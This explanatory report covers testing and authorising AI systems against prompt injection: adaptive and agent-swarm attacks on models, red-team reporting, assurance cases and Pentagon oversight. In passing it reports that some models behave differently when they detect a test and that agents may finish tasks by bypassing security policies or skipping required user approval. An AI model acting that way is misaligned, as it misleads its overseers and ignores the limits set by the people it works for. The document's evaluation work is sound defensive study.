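Studies in 2026 generally confirmed that adaptive attacks work better than fixed ones, but the size of the difference varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small model and recorded the most successful attack against each. On average, these attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when they came from a fixed list and 41.8% when they were adaptive. On a second small model, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. The smaller gaps might be due to either less capable attackers or better defences.

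Defences outside the model have held up better so far. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get round it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used one attack template and one small model, and say that the result does not establish that such rules are harder to beat.

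*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary software that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Dividing 3 by 15,000 would put the highest plausible leak rate at 0.02% if the attacks were independent, but they came from one attacker that built on its earlier attempts. The experimenters also knew which secrets they had planted, whereas a ministry can't give a filter a list of every sensitive fact in its files.

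*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest warning about relying on a result of zero successes. Its attacker consisted of 16 AI agents, in eight teams, that shared notes and tried up to 320 hostile texts in each of 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, they never broke Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. With no successes in 100 scenarios, the rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 3%. But when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320. The 3% limit allowed for chance variation in the weaker attackers' results, but no such calculation can allow for a stronger attacker who wasn't in the test. The ministry's results could therefore become out of date when attackers get a better model, even if its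 assistant never changes.

Results also depend on what the attacker can see. When one of the weaker attackers could also read the target model's reasoning, it succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 8 of the 100 scenarios. Open-weight models did much worse against the strongest attacker. GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that blocked every public attack in CAISI's hijacking test, resisted it in only one scenario.

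These experiments also have limits. The attacker's goals were harmless, such as making an agent that was booking a tutoring session also record a set of vital signs, and a model might resist a harmful demand better. The researchers work for Google, whose newest model did best. They had also switched off Google's protections outside the model. When they compared their method with an existing one on 80 other scenarios, their method broke 6 and the older one broke 2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

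### Leaked tests and unrealistic conditions

As with the recogniser's pictures, a supplier that has trained its model on the test attacks can get a good score even if the model resists new attacks poorly. Suppose 100 of the ministry's 300 attacks came from a public list and the supplier had trained its model to resist them. If all 6 leaks came from the 200 new attacks, the leak rate for new attacks is 3%, which the overall figure of 2% understates. Reporting the results for old and new attacks separately would show the difference.

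Researchers often make this mistake themselves. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found data leakage in more than a fifth of the papers. The researchers had discussed only about 16% of the pitfalls that the review identified in their work. NIST now offers voluntary tests on data that developers don't see, beginning with three image analysis tasks.

Unrealistic test conditions are harder to correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and some error-prone models scored about as well as more reliable ones. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so their results may not accurately predict how they will behave in service.

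*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a simple way to make tests more realistic. Testers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply and examine the result. The ministry could do this with last year's enquiries and would probably find kinds of garbled summary that nobody had thought to test for. The method is less useful for testing resistance to attacks, because last year's mail contains few hostile messages and no types of attack invented since. The army could similarly replay film from old flights, but this would cover only places where it had already flown.

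Even in a realistic test, an AI agent can score well while behaving badly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent may complete its task by bypassing a security policy or ignoring a requirement to ask the user first. A tester who checks only whether the task was finished will count this as a success.

### Whether assessors agree

If two competent assessors reach different conclusions about the same system, the official's decision depends partly on which one the ministry hired. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to reduce this problem with fixed rules. An assessor looks for specified evidence in a project's files and scores each security control, such as vulnerability scanning, from 0 to 3. A program then calculates how feasible each of 54 kinds of attack would be. Huang's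 team tested this on five open-source AI projects, using the 15 of 62 controls that an outsider could check from public files.

A second assessor rescored two of the projects. The two assessors gave the same score for 18 of 30 controls (60%) and were within one point on 11 of the other 12. Given how often each assessor used each score, chance alone would produce about 32% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, which here is (60 − 32) / (100 − 32), or 0.41. That is only moderate agreement, even though both used the same files and scoring guide. They disagreed most when documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it. Thirty controls scored by one pair of assessors are too few to say how well others would agree.

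The program always gives the same answer from the same scores, and formal checks confirmed that it follows its rules, but people have to choose those rules. The framework adds up its results into an index with a maximum of 324, where higher is worse. Under the normal rules, the five projects scored from 198 to 324. Under a stricter version, which did not let one control make up for another, all five scored 324, and improving several controls did not change the scores. A policy choice can therefore determine whether the same evidence separates the projects or makes them all look equally bad. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking that a set of rules can still distinguish between projects.

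### Whether assessments predict incidents

Assessors could agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues say that their framework does not predict how often incidents will happen. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, calls for studies of whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors get consistent results, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. The experts ranked better assessment and auditing methods seventh in importance among the field's priorities, but did not rank them in the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

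Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could profit from the agenda's recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several other authors, had independent reviewers look for bias. The agenda's call for studies of whether assessments work seems unlikely to be just a sales pitch, because the results could embarrass assessors.

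Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of systems that score badly have a serious incident each year, compared with 5% of those that score well. Researchers would need to follow about 435 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single ministry has that many, so agencies would have to share their scores and incident records. The comparison could also be misleading. Organisations with valuable secrets may spend more on security and score well, yet suffer more incidents because more people attack them. Organisations that monitor closely will also find leaks that others miss. Until someone does such a study, a good score is a reasoned opinion about a system's security, and nobody knows how well it predicts incidents.

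### What a test report must state

There is little official guidance on reporting attack tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The paper excludes both red-team tests and the interpretation of results, but some of its advice still applies. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, check automatic graders against human judgement, and record every change they make to the test and its effect on the results.

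The table shows what a sound report would contain for the two invented systems. All the entries are invented.

| What to state | Office assistant | Vehicle recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system | Model version, filters, permissions and standing instructions | Model version, camera, processor and alert setting |
| Attacker | Could only send mail; had two weeks and a practice copy | Could alter vehicles; had netting and paint but no access to the model |
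| Counts | 6 leaks in 300 attempts: 30 new messages, each sent ten times; one message caused all 6 | Found 19 of 20 hidden vehicles; wrongly marked 5 of 100 civilian ones |
| 95% interval | 0.1% to 17% of such messages can cause a leak | Detection 75% to nearly 100%; false alarms 2% to 11% |
| Meaning of success | A planted marker reached an outside address; two people checked every log | A correct marker reached the map within ten seconds |
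| Ordinary work | Completed 188 of 200 normal tasks | Operators' results with and without the recogniser |
| Expected results in use | About 218 filter alarms a day, 18 of them real | If 5% of vehicles are hostile, about half of alerts are wrong |
| Not tested | Calendar invitations, add-ons, attacks by the supplier's staff | Snow, night, jamming combined with netting |

The report should also state who paid for the tests, who ran them and whether the supplier had seen any of the attacks. Based on the entries above, the ministry could claim that one of 30 new messages, written in two weeks by people who could practise on a copy of the assistant, caused leaks in 6 of 10 attempts. These results would not justify calling the assistant 98% secure, because that figure depends on how many times the testers chose to send each message.

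## Deciding whether to deploy and when to assess again

In the invented ministry's tests, one of 30 new hostile messages got data out of the assistant, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts. The assistant also completed 188 of 200 ordinary tasks. The official can now approve the assistant, restrict what it may do, allow a limited trial or refuse it.

### Setting limits before the tests

Writing down the acceptable limit on leaks before the tests begin makes it harder for an official who has waited a year for a product to argue that a 2% leak rate is low. Suppose the ministry's limit is one leak a year, and it receives 20 hostile messages on each of 250 working days, or 5,000 a year. Then no more than 0.02% of them may succeed. To support a claim that the product meets this limit, testers would need to try 15,000 different attacks without a single success, using the rule of thumb that the highest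 plausible success rate is then 3 divided by the number of attacks.

No ministry will write 15,000 attacks. It could settle for 300 different attacks without a leak, but a true leak rate of 1%, or 50 leaks a year, would still be plausible. It could instead remove the assistant's ability to send anything out, which engineers can check directly. An official who does this arithmetic early will know which limits a red team can test and which require a design change.

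The ministry also needs to set a minimum for usefulness, such as completing 180 of 200 ordinary tasks, and a limit at which it will switch the assistant off after launch. An official may still change a limit after seeing the results, since the first one may have been a poor guess. The official should explain the change in writing, and someone with no stake in the purchase should read the explanation.

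### Arguing that the system is safe enough

An assurance case connects the test results to the decision. Engineers who work on oil platforms and railways usually call it a safety case. If the assistant may read and draft but not send, the main claim could be that a stranger's message can't get confidential data out of the ministry unless a clerk sends it. Four narrower claims support this:

1. The assistant's account can't send messages, share files or run code. Engineers inspect the settings and try each action.
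2. The mail program fetches nothing from outside when it displays an answer. Testers record the network traffic to confirm this.
3. Clerks notice when a draft contains something the recipient shouldn't have. The ministry slips doctored drafts into their work and counts how many they stop.
4. The supplier can't change any of this unnoticed. The contract requires notice, and staff check the settings every week.

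Set out like this, the third claim is plainly the weakest, because it depends on tired people reading carefully.

An assurance case can also give false comfort. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser wrongly endorsed their work. The ministry could guard against this by paying someone to argue that the main claim is false and giving that argument to the official along with the case.

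### Who signs and who may waive

In a US federal agency, the official who authorises a system has to be senior enough to answer for the consequences. Staff can prepare everything, but under NIST's rules they can't sign in that official's place. The chief AI officer may waive requirements for civilian high-impact AI. Three senior officials review and approve autonomous weapons, though the deputy secretary of defense may waive their review.

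Waiving a requirement does not reduce the risk. If an official waives the jamming tests for the hypothetical vehicle recogniser, an enemy can jam it just as easily, and the army knows less about what will happen. A useful waiver therefore states what was not measured, who accepts the risk, what restriction replaces the test and when the waiver expires. Waivers can also accumulate. One official may waive a test, another a supplier check and a third operator training, each on reasonable grounds, so whoever gives final approval needs to see all three waivers together.

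The person who authorises a system should not be someone whose career depends on delivering it on time. The Army official who wrote the memo criticising the new command network was responsible for authorising it, not for getting it finished. To be independent, the person authorising a system also needs money for tests, access to the system and someone more senior to appeal to.

The Pentagon has made its AI office less independent in this sense. In August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under the head of research and engineering. The move was meant to help "drive AI adoption", according to the memo ordering it, which is quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Within that office, the Responsible AI Division had to both build trust through rigorous assessment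 and streamline policy barriers, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). These tasks often fit together, since people adopt tools they trust, but when a test result would delay a launch, the same staff have to choose between them.

### Deciding on the office assistant

The ministry should let the assistant read and draft messages but not send them by itself. If unsupervised sending saved each of the 5,000 staff five minutes a day on top of what drafting saves, the ministry would gain about 104,000 hours a year. If strangers' messages succeeded as often as the red team's, 2% of 5,000 messages, or 100, would cause leaks. The ministry would therefore gain about 1,040 hours of work for each leak of confidential files, but the people whose files leaked would get none of that time.

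The estimate is very uncertain. The interval for the share of hostile messages that can cause a leak runs from 0.1% to 17%, or 5 to 850 messages a year. Real senders may also be less skilled than the red team. But even 5 is above the limit of one leak a year, so the official doesn't need a better estimate to refuse unsupervised sending.

Approval by a clerk is not enough on its own either. If 100 hostile messages a year produce a draft containing secrets and clerks stop 90 of these drafts, 10 still go out. The ministry can reduce this number by using ordinary software to ensure that, while drafting a reply to an outsider, the assistant can open only that correspondence and the files the clerk has picked. A hidden instruction can then expose the file on parking permits but not the rest of the mailbox.

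| What the assistant would do | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise mail | Approve | No personnel files; no outside images or links; staff compare a monthly sample with the originals |
| Draft replies | Approve | Only files the clerk picks; the clerk checks the recipient and text, then sends |
| Forward mail inside the ministry | Trial with 30 staff for six weeks | Planted markers in secret files; someone reads the logs every day |
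| Send messages outside by itself | Refuse for now | The ministry reconsiders after a year of drafting |
| Summarise appeals for the people who decide them | Refuse for now | Needs separate tests of accuracy and over-reliance |
| Install add-ons | Refuse | The ministry may assess a particular add-on on request |

If the ministry wants to send some replies automatically sooner, it could begin with a fixed acknowledgement that a letter has arrived. The assistant would write none of the text, so a stranger couldn't use the acknowledgement to extract data. Refusing the assistant altogether would probably lead staff to use private chatbots.

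The army's evidence supports a narrower approval. Testers tried the recogniser in daylight without snow, so the army could approve it for those conditions and require a second source before anyone orders a strike on a marked vehicle. It can postpone flights at night and in snow until each condition has been tested, as with the C-17's parachute drops.

### The dispute over speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for becoming an "AI first" force. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes its two most contested measures. The Pentagon must adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, and a Barrier Removal Board may waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring that Congress did not write into law. The board can presumably waive much of Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon wrote, but it can't waive the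 operational tests that the law requires before a major weapon goes into full production.

Supporters of faster deployment point to rivals, and GAO notes that US adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. An army that takes a year to approve a model gives its soldiers one that is a year old. Delay can also harm security, because the newest commercial models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2024. Some faults appear only when ordinary people use a system for ordinary work, so assessors can learn things from a small early release that they would not learn from another month in a laboratory. Kane and Chaudhry accept part of this case and consider the Pentagon's removal of barriers long overdue.

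Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon added suppliers of frontier models without also building up its ability to evaluate them. On 1 May 2026, it went from one approved supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each supplier released a model every three months, evaluators would receive 32 a year. If each evaluation took 30 days, two or three would usually be under way at once, not counting assessments of particular uses. Although NSPM-11 ordered standard test methods, Kane and Chaudhry also object that it calls for assurance without saying which office should provide it or who will pay.

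The stakes are high because the models already help to choose targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. One officer checking them all would have had about 86 seconds for each. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators stop using a system when they run into failures they weren't warned about. As evidence of unreliability, they cite a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark shows how much reliability can vary between models and tasks.

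Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, made a related argument about contracts the Pentagon gave four AI companies in 2025. Khlaaf said that proper testing takes much longer than those contracts allowed, and that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military work. Khlaaf also considers commercial models a much greater security threat than purpose-built military ones. This claim is less certain because far more people have attacked the leading commercial models, and their makers have had more chances to fix them.

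Khlaaf also cited cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to about 46, saying that much of its work was redundant and not required by law. The armed services still have their own test commands, and the law still requires operational tests. But with half the staff, the office must oversee fewer programmes or spend less time on each, and Congress created it because the services' own testers were too close to the developers. No public measurement shows whether tests have become worse since, and the Pentagon may not know either. It lost about 10% of its civilian staff in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects, according to *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026).

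Much of this dispute depends on what takes up the time. Removing a two-month wait for a signature would not reduce safety, but removing two months of red-team testing would leave users to find the faults. The Pentagon could settle part of the argument by publishing how long each step takes. Rules may not be the main obstacle, since the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the strategy's first demonstrations even though it had a board that could waive rules.

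A single deadline makes little sense for assessing both a new model in the ministry's assistant and a model that proposes targets. Thirty days could be enough for the assistant. Testers could run saved attacks in the first week, have a red team write new ones over the next two weeks and give the model to 30 clerks in the fourth, while the limits on permissions stayed in place. Thirty days is too short for the model that proposes targets, which needs trials with trained staff, real data feeds and deliberately false reports.

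### What GAO found in October 2026

The Pentagon calls making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI", and GAO examined how well the department does this for its October report. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports the results of a survey in which ten parts of the department each answered questions about one use of AI. Four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Four had not identified operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

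Ten chosen cases can't show how common these gaps are among the 378 uses the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, a count officials thought was too low. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, so the strategy didn't cause the gaps, but it called for the department to move faster while they existed.

The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force had trouble learning about other organisations' practices while it built its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

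Staffing was worse, with three of the office's ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, also reports. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but gave no completion date. It agreed only in part to GAO's earlier advice on defining its AI workforce, and GAO lists the recommendation to assign responsibility for defining it as open.

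### Which changes reopen an approval

An approval applies to a particular model with particular data, permissions and uses. If any of these changes, the official has to work out which evidence still applies. A result still applies if what it measured has stayed the same and doesn't depend on what changed. For example, a rule that blocks outgoing messages works with any model, but a clerk may miss more bad drafts when a new model writes more convincingly.

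| Change | What to test again | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or retrains the model | Attacks, ordinary tasks, clerks' checking | Tests of permission limits and network blocks |
| Someone edits the standing instructions or a filter | Attacks and ordinary tasks | Tests of permission limits; supplier checks |
| The assistant gets access to personnel files | Threat model, leak tests with new markers | Tests of the ways out |
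| The assistant may send messages | The whole assurance case | Accuracy of summaries |
| Staff use summaries to decide appeals | Accuracy, over-reliance, legal classification | Most security tests |
| The army takes the recogniser to a snowy region | Detection and false alarms in snow | Tests of the map software |
| The enemy adopts new netting | Detection of vehicles under that netting | Results for uncovered vehicles |

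Small edits to an AI system can have large effects. In July 2025 Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute attributes this to a change in Grok's standing instructions, not in the model. A ministry that retested only new model versions would not have tested that change.

A new version of a system can get the same score as the old one but fail different tasks. Suppose the new version also completes 188 of 200 ordinary tasks, but only 3 of its 12 failures are the same as before. It has fixed 9 old faults and introduced 9 new ones, perhaps in work that clerks had learned to trust. Comparing the two versions task by task would reveal this.

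Changing supplier means replacing the model in many systems at once. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September 2026 to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Tests of an application running on Claude are weak evidence about the same application running on another model. But assessors can reuse the test reports, false documents and scoring rules, so a second assessment should take less time than the first.

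Agencies can also share evidence. After reviewing 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that all four require staff to collect and share lessons from such purchases, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. One ministry could reuse another's test attacks, but would have to run them against its own permissions.

### When an outside discovery reopens an approval

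An approval can become doubtful even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose researchers announce that they have found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but don't name the algorithms or publish their methods, to avoid helping attackers.

The invented ministry's approval assumes that encryption protects its mail on the way to the supplier. The official can't tell whether the weaknesses affect that encryption, and switching the assistant off would probably be an overreaction. But staff can list every claim in the assurance case that relies on cryptography, such as those about the link to the supplier, stored files, log-ins and the signatures on updates. They can then ask the supplier which algorithms it uses for each and how soon it can replace them.

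Which cryptography to replace first depends partly on how long the data must stay secret. An eavesdropper can record encrypted mail today and decode it years later, which matters for talks with a foreign government but hardly at all for parking permits. For the army, the position of a tank is soon out of date, but an enemy who could forge commands to a drone would be dangerous at once. Replacing the cryptography in hundreds of drones also takes longer than updating an online service. None of this affects the tests of whether the assistant follows hidden instructions or the recogniser finds tanks, so neither organisation has to repeat them.

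### Continuous authorisation and monitoring

An authorisation to operate has traditionally lasted up to three years, which is far too long for a model that its supplier replaces every few months. Under continuous authorisation, an agency keeps its approval for as long as it can show that its safeguards work. A Pentagon memo of February 2022 set three conditions: constant monitoring of security controls, the ability to respond to attacks in real time, and an approved method of building software securely.

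These conditions suit servers better than models. A monitoring program can detect a missing software patch within minutes, but it won't detect that the assistant has become easier to deceive unless someone keeps trying to deceive it. Suppose the ministry sends 100 hostile test messages a week to a copy of the assistant and investigates whenever 6 or more succeed. If the true success rate stays at 2% and the attempts are independent, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every 65 weeks. If the rate jumps to 6%, the ministry will notice in about two weeks on average. These tests detect changes in the assistant, but a red team still has to write new messages to keep up with attackers.

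A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires parts of the department to verify an AI capability's performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously in use, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Software teams that use AI must also record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. These records would let an official identify every program that relied on a model later found to be faulty.

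The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* goes further, proposing that the Pentagon set safety thresholds before it awards a contract, have its own staff attack the product, keep results in a central repository and test again after deployment. The Pentagon would also measure how well people work with the AI. In one air combat programme, test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. According to the proposal, there is no consensus on how often to retest. A sensible starting point is to test after every change, run cheap automatic tests weekly, and bring in a red team more often where an error would do more harm. One drawback of a central repository is that suppliers may train their models to pass tests that stay in use for years.

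Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it. The ministry should name the person who can switch off the assistant, including at weekends, and decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown. One planted marker arriving at an outside address might be enough. Staff should also report near misses, such as a clerk catching a draft that contained another citizen's medical details, because the ministry will probably see many of these before it has a serious leak. The ministry can turn each report into a new test. If staff fear blame, they will report fewer near misses, and the assistant will look safer than it is.

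### The defence bill for 2027

Congress has considered requiring the Pentagon to do parts of this. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed three sections on AI, set out in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

The first would create one programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. It would cover near misses as well as actual harm, give analysts access to logs, and protect people who report in good faith from retaliation. For the most serious category, the department would have to confirm that any repairs in its plan were in place before continuing to use the system. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031. This design is good because it connects reports to retesting and to restrictions on use.

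The second proposal would set up a framework for deploying models within 30 days of their public release. It would apply to platforms shared across the department, such as GenAI.mil, and not to single weapon programmes. Evaluators could reuse documents from earlier authorisations, and the framework would include attack tests, continuous monitoring and a register of each model's versions and security status. Existing testing rules would still apply. However, the department would have to report every year how long evaluation, authorisation and deployment take, but not how many attacks succeeded, which would give it a reason to favour speed.

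The third would require the Pentagon to rewrite its weapons policy within a year of the bill becoming law, and to extend it to AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force. A language model can currently propose targets without any review under Directive 3000.09, and the extension would close that gap. The new policy would have to include procedures for fielding systems quickly after a material change to their software, models or data, and timetables for reviewing systems already approved.

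A bipartisan Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

The defence bill was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The House and Senate both released versions that day, and differences remained (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The House Rules Committee planned to meet on the House version the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the deputy directors of the operational test office and on an alternative route for testing some programmes. The subcommittee's three AI proposals date from May, and negotiators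 often change or drop such proposals, so a programme manager should check the enacted text before planning around any of them.
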